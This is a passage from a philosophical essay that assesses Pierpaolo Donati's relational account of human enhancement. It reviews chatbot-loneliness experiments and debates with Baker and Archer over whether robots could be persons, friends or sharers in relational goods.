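Since Donati wrote, several research teams have run experiments on how chatbots affect people's social lives. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which the psychologist Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some chatted with "Sam", an AI "friend" designed to be as supportive as possible, some texted a first-year student they did not know, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. Students felt less negative after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. But only those who texted a fellow student were less lonely at the end, and they were also the most likely to continue afterwards.

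Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy to a person. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, and that with a chatbot "you never have the chance to give something back". Li's point is very close to Donati's idea of a relational good. The researchers stress that they did not find the chatbot harmful, and that more isolated people, such as some elderly people, might benefit more than students do.

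In a longer experiment, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported that it had done more for their relationships with family and friends, but their social health scores did not support this.

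General chatbots matter more for Donati's argument, because people use them mainly to get things done. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, saw more people in person and felt more supported. Neither the amount they worked nor their emotional state changed significantly.

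The effects were small, at about a tenth of a standard deviation for loneliness and just under a fifth for in-person contact. Participants knew what they had given up and reported on their own social lives, so some may have made a special effort or expected to feel better. When the two-week group described how their social lives had changed, about 42% of the answers mentioned an improvement and about as many mentioned little or no change. About 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Among the 442 people who answered a further survey two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness remained, though those who had stopped for longer also said they were still using AI less.

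Dependence is harder to study, because experimenters rarely control how much people use a chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time on it ended up lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and socialised less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how much time to spend, so growing loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more. The study also had no group without a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found no link between people's usual daily time on AI and how much their loneliness fell without it, although people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from going without.

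By Donati's criterion, Sam was at best a weak enhancement. It improved the students' moods but does not seem to have brought them closer to other people. An assistant that speeds up someone's work but leads them to ask colleagues for help less often is a less human enhancement than it looks, though the loss that Zhao and colleagues measured is modest and might well be worth it for some people. These verdicts are provisional because the main measures in all four experiments cover only the participants, not their friends or colleagues.

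### Who judges, and what to weigh

Donati wants everyone concerned to help steer technology, so one might let them decide whether a relation is good. But newer staff at the British banks mostly accepted competition with their colleagues as "the way it is", and they might approve the scorecard. An outsider who overruled them would need to appeal to an idea of human fulfilment. Donati has one, and he says his chapter aims to put into practice the outlook of *Laudato si'*, the 2015 encyclical in which Pope Francis argues that people cannot heal their relationship with nature without healing their relationships with one another. Many people who do not share the Pope's faith would agree with him about the value of trust and friendship, but they may well disagree with Donati on harder questions, such as how much a grown daughter owes to a demanding family.

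Donati also gives no way to weigh one person's gain against harm to a relation. Consider a man with severe dyslexia whose sister used to read him his letters. Now an AI reads them, which gives him privacy and independence and saves her a weekly trip, but they see each other less. He may think the change is worthwhile while she does not. Some relations also ought to end. If a chatbot helped a woman to leave a violent husband, Donati could say that the marriage was a relational evil. But he would have to judge the marriage before he could judge the chatbot, and people who consult a chatbot about their marriage are often unsure whether the marriage is good.

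Whether a purely medical aid counts as human depends on how strictly one reads the criterion. An automatic insulin pump may keep a hermit healthy without affecting his relations with anybody. If an enhancement must benefit social life, the pump fails, which is hard to accept. If it need only *allow* good relations, the pump passes, but so does almost anything that keeps people alive and well. Donati could avoid the problem by exempting therapy, and in one passage he does reserve enhancement "in the proper sense" for devices that go well beyond it. But his definition in Carrigan and Porpora covers help with any internal or external limitation, which includes the pump. Exempting therapy would also put cochlear implants outside the criterion, though these medical devices do much of their good by letting people talk to each other.

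## Whether humans have a core that machines cannot share

Donati's criterion for enhancement gives relationships between people a value that he thinks no machine could supply. His defence of this starts from an account of the mind, which he sketches in Carrigan and Porpora and fills out elsewhere. Put in steps, the argument runs:

1. A mind emerges from a brain, the internal and external factors that stimulate it, and the relations between the two, which make a contribution of their own.
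2. A machine's relations have a different structure, both inside it and with the world outside.
3. Human and artificial minds are therefore "incommensurable" orders of reality.
4. The kind of relationship depends on the kind of subjects in it, so a relationship between a human and a robot differs in kind from one between two humans.
5. Humans and robots therefore cannot form a "we" that believes something together, or produce relational goods.

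The relations in step 1 are easy to overlook. When a woman answers the phone and hears at once that her brother has been crying, a full explanation of what she hears has to include their relationship as well as her brain and the sound, because thirty years of dealing with him have shaped how her brain responds to his voice.

### What the argument assumes

Nothing in step 1 excludes machines. A robot has a processor and a trained network in place of a brain, sensors and stored data that stimulate it, and a history of learning that affects how it responds. The argument therefore depends on step 2, and Donati's reasons for it are brief. In *Impact of AI/Robotics on Human Relations*, he follows the French philosopher Catherine Malabou in saying that robots will never have the plasticity of the human mind, since no two brains are identical. But two robots that started as copies would also diverge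 if they kept learning from different owners. He also says that human relationships must be open to the world, whereas machines stay closed in on themselves. A chatbot that revises its answer when a user objects seems to contradict this, unless he means that nothing in the exchange matters to the chatbot, which would be a better argument but is not one he makes.

Donati's best reason is that the human mind changes through relationships that only a body makes possible, as when a baby learns what comfort is because her father holds her. No chatbot has grown up this way. But step 2 requires that nothing else could have the same effect on a mind, and Donati does not show that.

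Step 4 has a logical gap. Donati supports the step in a footnote with the philosophical idea of supervenience. One set of properties, A, supervenes on another, B, if two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. Here A would be the qualities of a relationship and B the qualities of the parties. Supervenience guarantees that the same B gives the same A, but Donati needs a different B to give a different A, which does not follow. For example, a pendulum clock and a quartz clock work differently, yet both can tell the right time. The footnote ends by saying, correctly, that the two relationships would be equivalent "if the robot were human", but the dispute is about robots that are not human.

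Some evidence suggests that people treat the two relationships differently. In the loneliness experiment with the chatbot Sam, students were more likely to return empathy to a human stranger than to Sam. But the experiment tested only one chatbot, and step 5 is a claim about every possible robot. Donati is less certain elsewhere in the 2021 chapter, where he calls friendship with robots "unlikely" and accepts that social robots can have "quasi-social relationships" with their users. As it stands, his argument mostly assumes that the two relationships differ, which is what it is supposed to establish.

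### Baker's replaceable body

Baker, Donati's main philosophical opponent here, thinks that the kind of body matters much less. *The dream of transcending the human through the digital matrix* quotes her view that something is a person if it has a first-person perspective, the ability to think of oneself as oneself, or a narrowly defined capacity for one. A dog can want food, but a person can also wonder whether she eats too much. A *human* person is a person constituted by a human body, roughly as a statue is constituted by a lump of bronze. The statue and the bronze are in the same place, but only the bronze would survive being melted down.

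Baker then imagines synthetic parts replacing the parts of her body until it is no longer a human animal. As long as her first-person perspective stayed intact, she writes, "I would continue to exist and I would continue to be a person". If nothing had that perspective, she would no longer exist. She does not believe in immaterial souls, and thinks that natural selection produced our capacity for such thoughts. Her thought experiment implies that synthetic material would be no obstacle to being a person, but it starts with an existing person, so it does not show that engineers could build one from scratch.

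Donati objects that Baker splits the mind from the body, which he regards as a return to Descartes. He also accuses her of ignoring relations, because she separates being human from being a person and leaves out how other people shape a person's inner life. He might say that a mother with synthetic hands would touch her children differently, they would respond differently, and she would come to think of herself differently as a result.

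The comparison with Descartes is unfair. Baker thinks that a person always needs some body, as Donati himself reports in the 2021 chapter. In *Human Persons as Social Entities* (2015), which Donati lists among his references, she also argues that a full first-person perspective requires a language and therefore a community of speakers. Baker and Donati disagree about whether relations are part of what a person is. Donati thinks they are, while Baker can grant that nobody learns to say "I" alone and still hold that the ability to think "I" makes someone a person. Her thought experiment cannot settle this, because both would expect the patient to wake up changed in some ways and the same in others.

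### Archer's robot colleague

Archer, who wrote *The Relational Subject* with Donati, takes a position much closer to Baker's. In *Friendship between human beings and AI robots?* (2021), she argues that a person needs a body of some kind, a first-person perspective, reflexivity, and concerns, meaning things that matter enough to act on. None of these has to be human. However, she thinks an AI would acquire them in a different order. A human child develops an "I" before a sense of "we", whereas an AI would begin with a "we", by working with somebody, and develop an "I" from that.

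Her example is a medical researcher, Homer, whose grant pays for a robot assistant called Ali. At first Ali only runs computations on data about a lethal tumour. When some cases cast doubt on Homer's hypothesis, the two discuss it and realise they need qualitative data, which Ali has no software to analyse. Ali reads reviews of the available programs and takes responsibility for extending the research. Later he rewrites parts of his own programming to suit the project, sometimes making mistakes and correcting them.

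Archer thinks that friendship can grow from such work if it produces relational goods, starting with trust. Joint action alone is not enough, and she cites Paul Sheehy's example of four prisoners who row the same boat to escape but need not become friends. A "thick" friendship would also have to extend beyond work, and she imagines Homer and Ali discussing football, criticising films about robots and gambling online.

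She expects critics to say that machines lack morality, emotion and consciousness. On morality, she replies that people already obey many regulations only because of the fines. On emotion, she points out that people care enough about light bulbs to keep spares, without feeling anything about them. On consciousness, she relies on the inner conversation. She sees no reason why a robot that can speak and listen to others could not do both with itself.

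The Critical Realism Network's *CFP The Realist Approach to AI* (2023) calls Archer's work prescient, noting that she wrote it before the rise of chatbots. AI systems now do much of what she had to imagine, including writing out a line of reasoning, finding a mistake in it and starting again. This makes her account of reflexivity more plausible, but it does not show that the systems are aware of anything. The story of Ali cannot show this either, because Archer stipulates that he "wanted to help his boss" and knows how much he has learned. She assumes that a robot could be like Ali, which Donati assumes is impossible.

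### Donati's assessment of Archer

In *What is a person?* (2024), Donati divides Archer's theory into two periods. He largely admires the first, in which she argued that society does not simply mould people, because they reflect on their circumstances and decide what to do. But he thinks she makes the individual too independent, and that families, friends and even gangs influence the inner conversation more than she allows. In *Transcending Modernity with Relational Thinking* (2021), he had already argued that relational reflexivity connects people's actions with social structure, a role that Archer gave to personal reflexivity.

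Donati is much more critical of the second period, from about 2018 until her death in 2023, when she extended personhood to robots. He accurately reproduces her main propositions about personhood, and he is right that she saw friendship as a basis for giving AIs rights, such as holding a passport, standing for election and marrying. But her text contradicts his summary on several points.

Donati says that she strongly defended "Robophilia against Robophobia", but her stated aim was to break the deadlock between the two, and Porpora's *On robophilia and robophobia* (2021) describes her related chapter in *Post-Human Futures* as contrasting them. He is right about her sympathies, since she compares talk of what robots lack to the way colonisers portrayed colonised peoples. He also says she failed to recognise that the human body conditions the mind. Yet she writes that people can dread a plunge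 into Arctic water but cannot fear rusting, whereas rust and power cuts would be real dangers for a robot. Finally, he claims that she did not consider hybridisation, but she discussed it briefly and found the concept unhelpful because humans have been hybrids throughout recorded history.

A companion article, Donati's *Margaret Archer's theory of the human person* (2024), treats her willingness to grant personality to robots as proof that she took an individualising view of people. Her view is nearly the opposite. Ali becomes a person by working with Homer, so in his case the relationship comes before the individual. Archer also accuses her opponents of "robotic individualism".

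Donati's evidence for relational reflexivity includes a 2020 interview study of men who had committed homicide. He says they rebuilt their identities partly by feeling the pain of the victims' families, which shows that such reflection involves other people and the body. This may well be true of these men, but interviews with humans cannot rule out that other kinds of beings could reflect on their relationships.

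The two sociologists agree that humans and robots can work together, though Donati worries about risk and responsibility. He denies that robots can be persons, share in relational goods or be anyone's friend. Friendship "in the strict sense", he writes, requires "two human subjects", a condition no robot could meet, whatever it did. According to its publisher, *What is Essential to Being Human?*, a 2021 collection that Archer edited with Andrea Maccarini, sets a stricter test, in which anyone defending human uniqueness must name the property that makes humans special and explain why AI robots could not eventually acquire it.

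Coggins (2025) comes closer to this standard by naming honest communication about one's own life as a specific condition of friendship that robots cannot meet. Critics can at least examine that condition. For example, Ali could truthfully tell Homer about every project they had worked on, and critics could then debate whether that work amounts to a life.

### The human essence as a way of relating

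Donati's own candidate for the special property could be called relational essentialism. He thinks that humans do have an essence, but that it consists in a way of relating and has to be continually redrawn. Donati (2023), in *The Third (included) in the interdependence between the human and the social*, sets out three formulas for identity:

- *A = A*: the classical view, in which a thing is what it is without reference to anything else.
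- *A = not (non-A)*: the modern view, in which a thing is whatever its opposite is not.
- *A = Relation (A, non-A)*: his own view, in which identity emerges from a relation with something other.

He illustrates the last formula with John, who looks back on a conflicted life with his wife, Mary. John finds his identity by taking the marriage into account rather than denying that it affected him.

As a definition, the formula would be circular, because A appears on both sides. It makes better sense as a description of change, such as A(t+1) = R(A(t), non-A(t)). Who John is after a quarrel with Mary depends on who he was before it, on Mary, and on how the two relate. Donati seems to intend something like this, since he describes people as repeatedly re-entering their own identity. This reading would explain how an essence can change without disappearing. But the formula covers far more than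 human beings. Donati says that the identity of a family or a business is relational, and a chatbot that remembers its users would fit the formula too.

Donati is more specific in the abstract of *A critical realist perspective on humanness as a meaningful re‐entry* (2020), where he locates the human essence in "the impossibility for it to renounce the meaning of its own existence". He calls this essence "intransitive". In critical realism, the school of philosophy he and Archer belong to, that word describes things that exist whether or not anybody knows about them.

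People in despair sometimes say that their lives have no meaning. Donati could answer that they despair because the question still matters to them. Caring about that question is a much better candidate for a human core than plasticity, and it resembles what Archer calls concerns. A chatbot can already write a moving paragraph about the meaning of its existence, but that does not show that its existence matters to it. If a future machine did come to care, however, it would have the property Donati reserves for humans.

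### Dignity and the theological matrix

Donati thinks human dignity needs the support of both social relations and a "theological matrix" of ultimate values. In the 2019 article, he distinguishes the ways society rises above existing facts from a reality that society did not produce, because it comes before society and lies beyond it. He thinks dignity has real significance only if both exist. Otherwise it is only an abstract moral or legal notion, which lawmakers could presumably redefine. He makes a similar point about love. Everybody agrees that couples and families need it, but they also need to know what kind is worth pursuing, and he thinks they learn this from their culture's ultimate values.

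Donati says that he does not mean the dogmas of any particular faith. Yet in *The Third*, he says that Christian churches now face the task of understanding human relationality in the light of the Trinity. In traditional Christian teaching, the Father, Son and Holy Spirit are one God and are distinct only through their relations to one another. This model fits Donati's view that persons and relations are equally basic.

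Readers who don't share Donati's beliefs can ground dignity in something else, such as the ability to reason or to suffer. But machines already do a good deal of reasoning, so that ability might not exclude them from dignity for long. Donati's matrix does not clearly exclude them either. He writes that every being deserves the respect due to its own nature, so the respect a robot deserves still depends on its nature.

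### People who cannot generate relational goods

Donati writes in the same article that a person "is human, and becomes more human" to the extent that she generates relationships in which relational goods flourish. In *The Third*, he says that a man without ties is "not even a 'man'". Taken literally, these statements put in doubt whether newborn babies, people in comas and people with advanced dementia are human.

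He comes closest to an answer when he considers a different objection, that he treats relation both as already there and as something people must bring about. He replies that persons come into existence in a context that places them in relations, and must then act within those relations. The abstract of a 2019 chapter by Donati describes the unique relational nature of humans "both as constitution and activities". We can therefore distinguish the relations that make someone who they are (constitution) from what that person does with them (performance). A man in a coma performs nothing, but he is still his parents' son, and when his sister visits the hospital she is visiting him. In an article on care, Donati describes caring as the giving and receiving of a relationship, so the man can still have a part in it.

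But if others can place the man in relations without any contribution from him, a family could do the same for a robot that they name, talk to and mourn when it breaks. Donati would deny that this places the robot in relations. He says that a child who calls a robot his best friend has only a series of useful and satisfying exchanges with it. He could add that humans are born with a potential for relationships, but someone in a permanent coma has lost the ability to realise it. If having a human body is enough, then being human depends on biology and not, as Donati argues, on relations.

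The theological matrix would protect the man, because it places his dignity beyond anything that other people can give or take away. This is probably the answer Donati needs, but it makes his sociology depend heavily on his theology. He could also distinguish being *human*, which is all or nothing, from becoming more *humane*, which happens by degrees. According to its publisher, the Carrigan and Porpora volume defends a form of essentialism that justifies a "decent minimum life" for all persons. Only an essence that everyone has equally could justify that.

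### What better machines could refute

Donati grants that nobody can rule out robots that behave as though they think in the first person. Such a robot would be a problem for anyone who uses first-person thought to distinguish humans from machines, but Donati does not rely on it. Some of his other claims are easier to challenge.

| Donati's claim | Could progress in AI refute it? |
|---|---|
| Robots will never have the plasticity of a human mind | Yes, if robots kept learning and became as individual as people |
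| No AI can manage human relations as people do | Yes, as a claim about ability |
| Humans and robots cannot be friends | Yes, if results define friendship, as Archer thinks; no, if it requires two humans |
| Human and artificial minds are different orders of reality | Not by performance alone |
| Human dignity has a transcendent source | No |

The second claim is the most interesting to test. Donati describes success as arranging a relationship so that people share something essential while their differences flourish, and says that this "cannot ever happen for a machine". Suppose an AI helped two quarrelling sisters see the pattern in their quarrels and changed its approach when one of them felt it was taking sides, and the sisters were on good terms two years later. If this happened often, it would be strong evidence against his claim, especially since he admits that people frequently fail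 at this themselves. He could reply that the AI only helped and the sisters arranged the relationship themselves, since he expects future machines to help people in this way. He could not give that reply if the relationship were between a person and an AI, and the person knew exactly what the AI was and had good reason to trust it.

In the passage that Carrigan reproduces, Donati writes that whether machines can emulate the human mind is "not my problem". He can set the question aside when he discusses the humanted, because Marta may pick up habits from her assistant whether or not it has a mind. But the question matters to his claim that machines cannot be friends or share in relational goods, because that claim depends on what the machines are.
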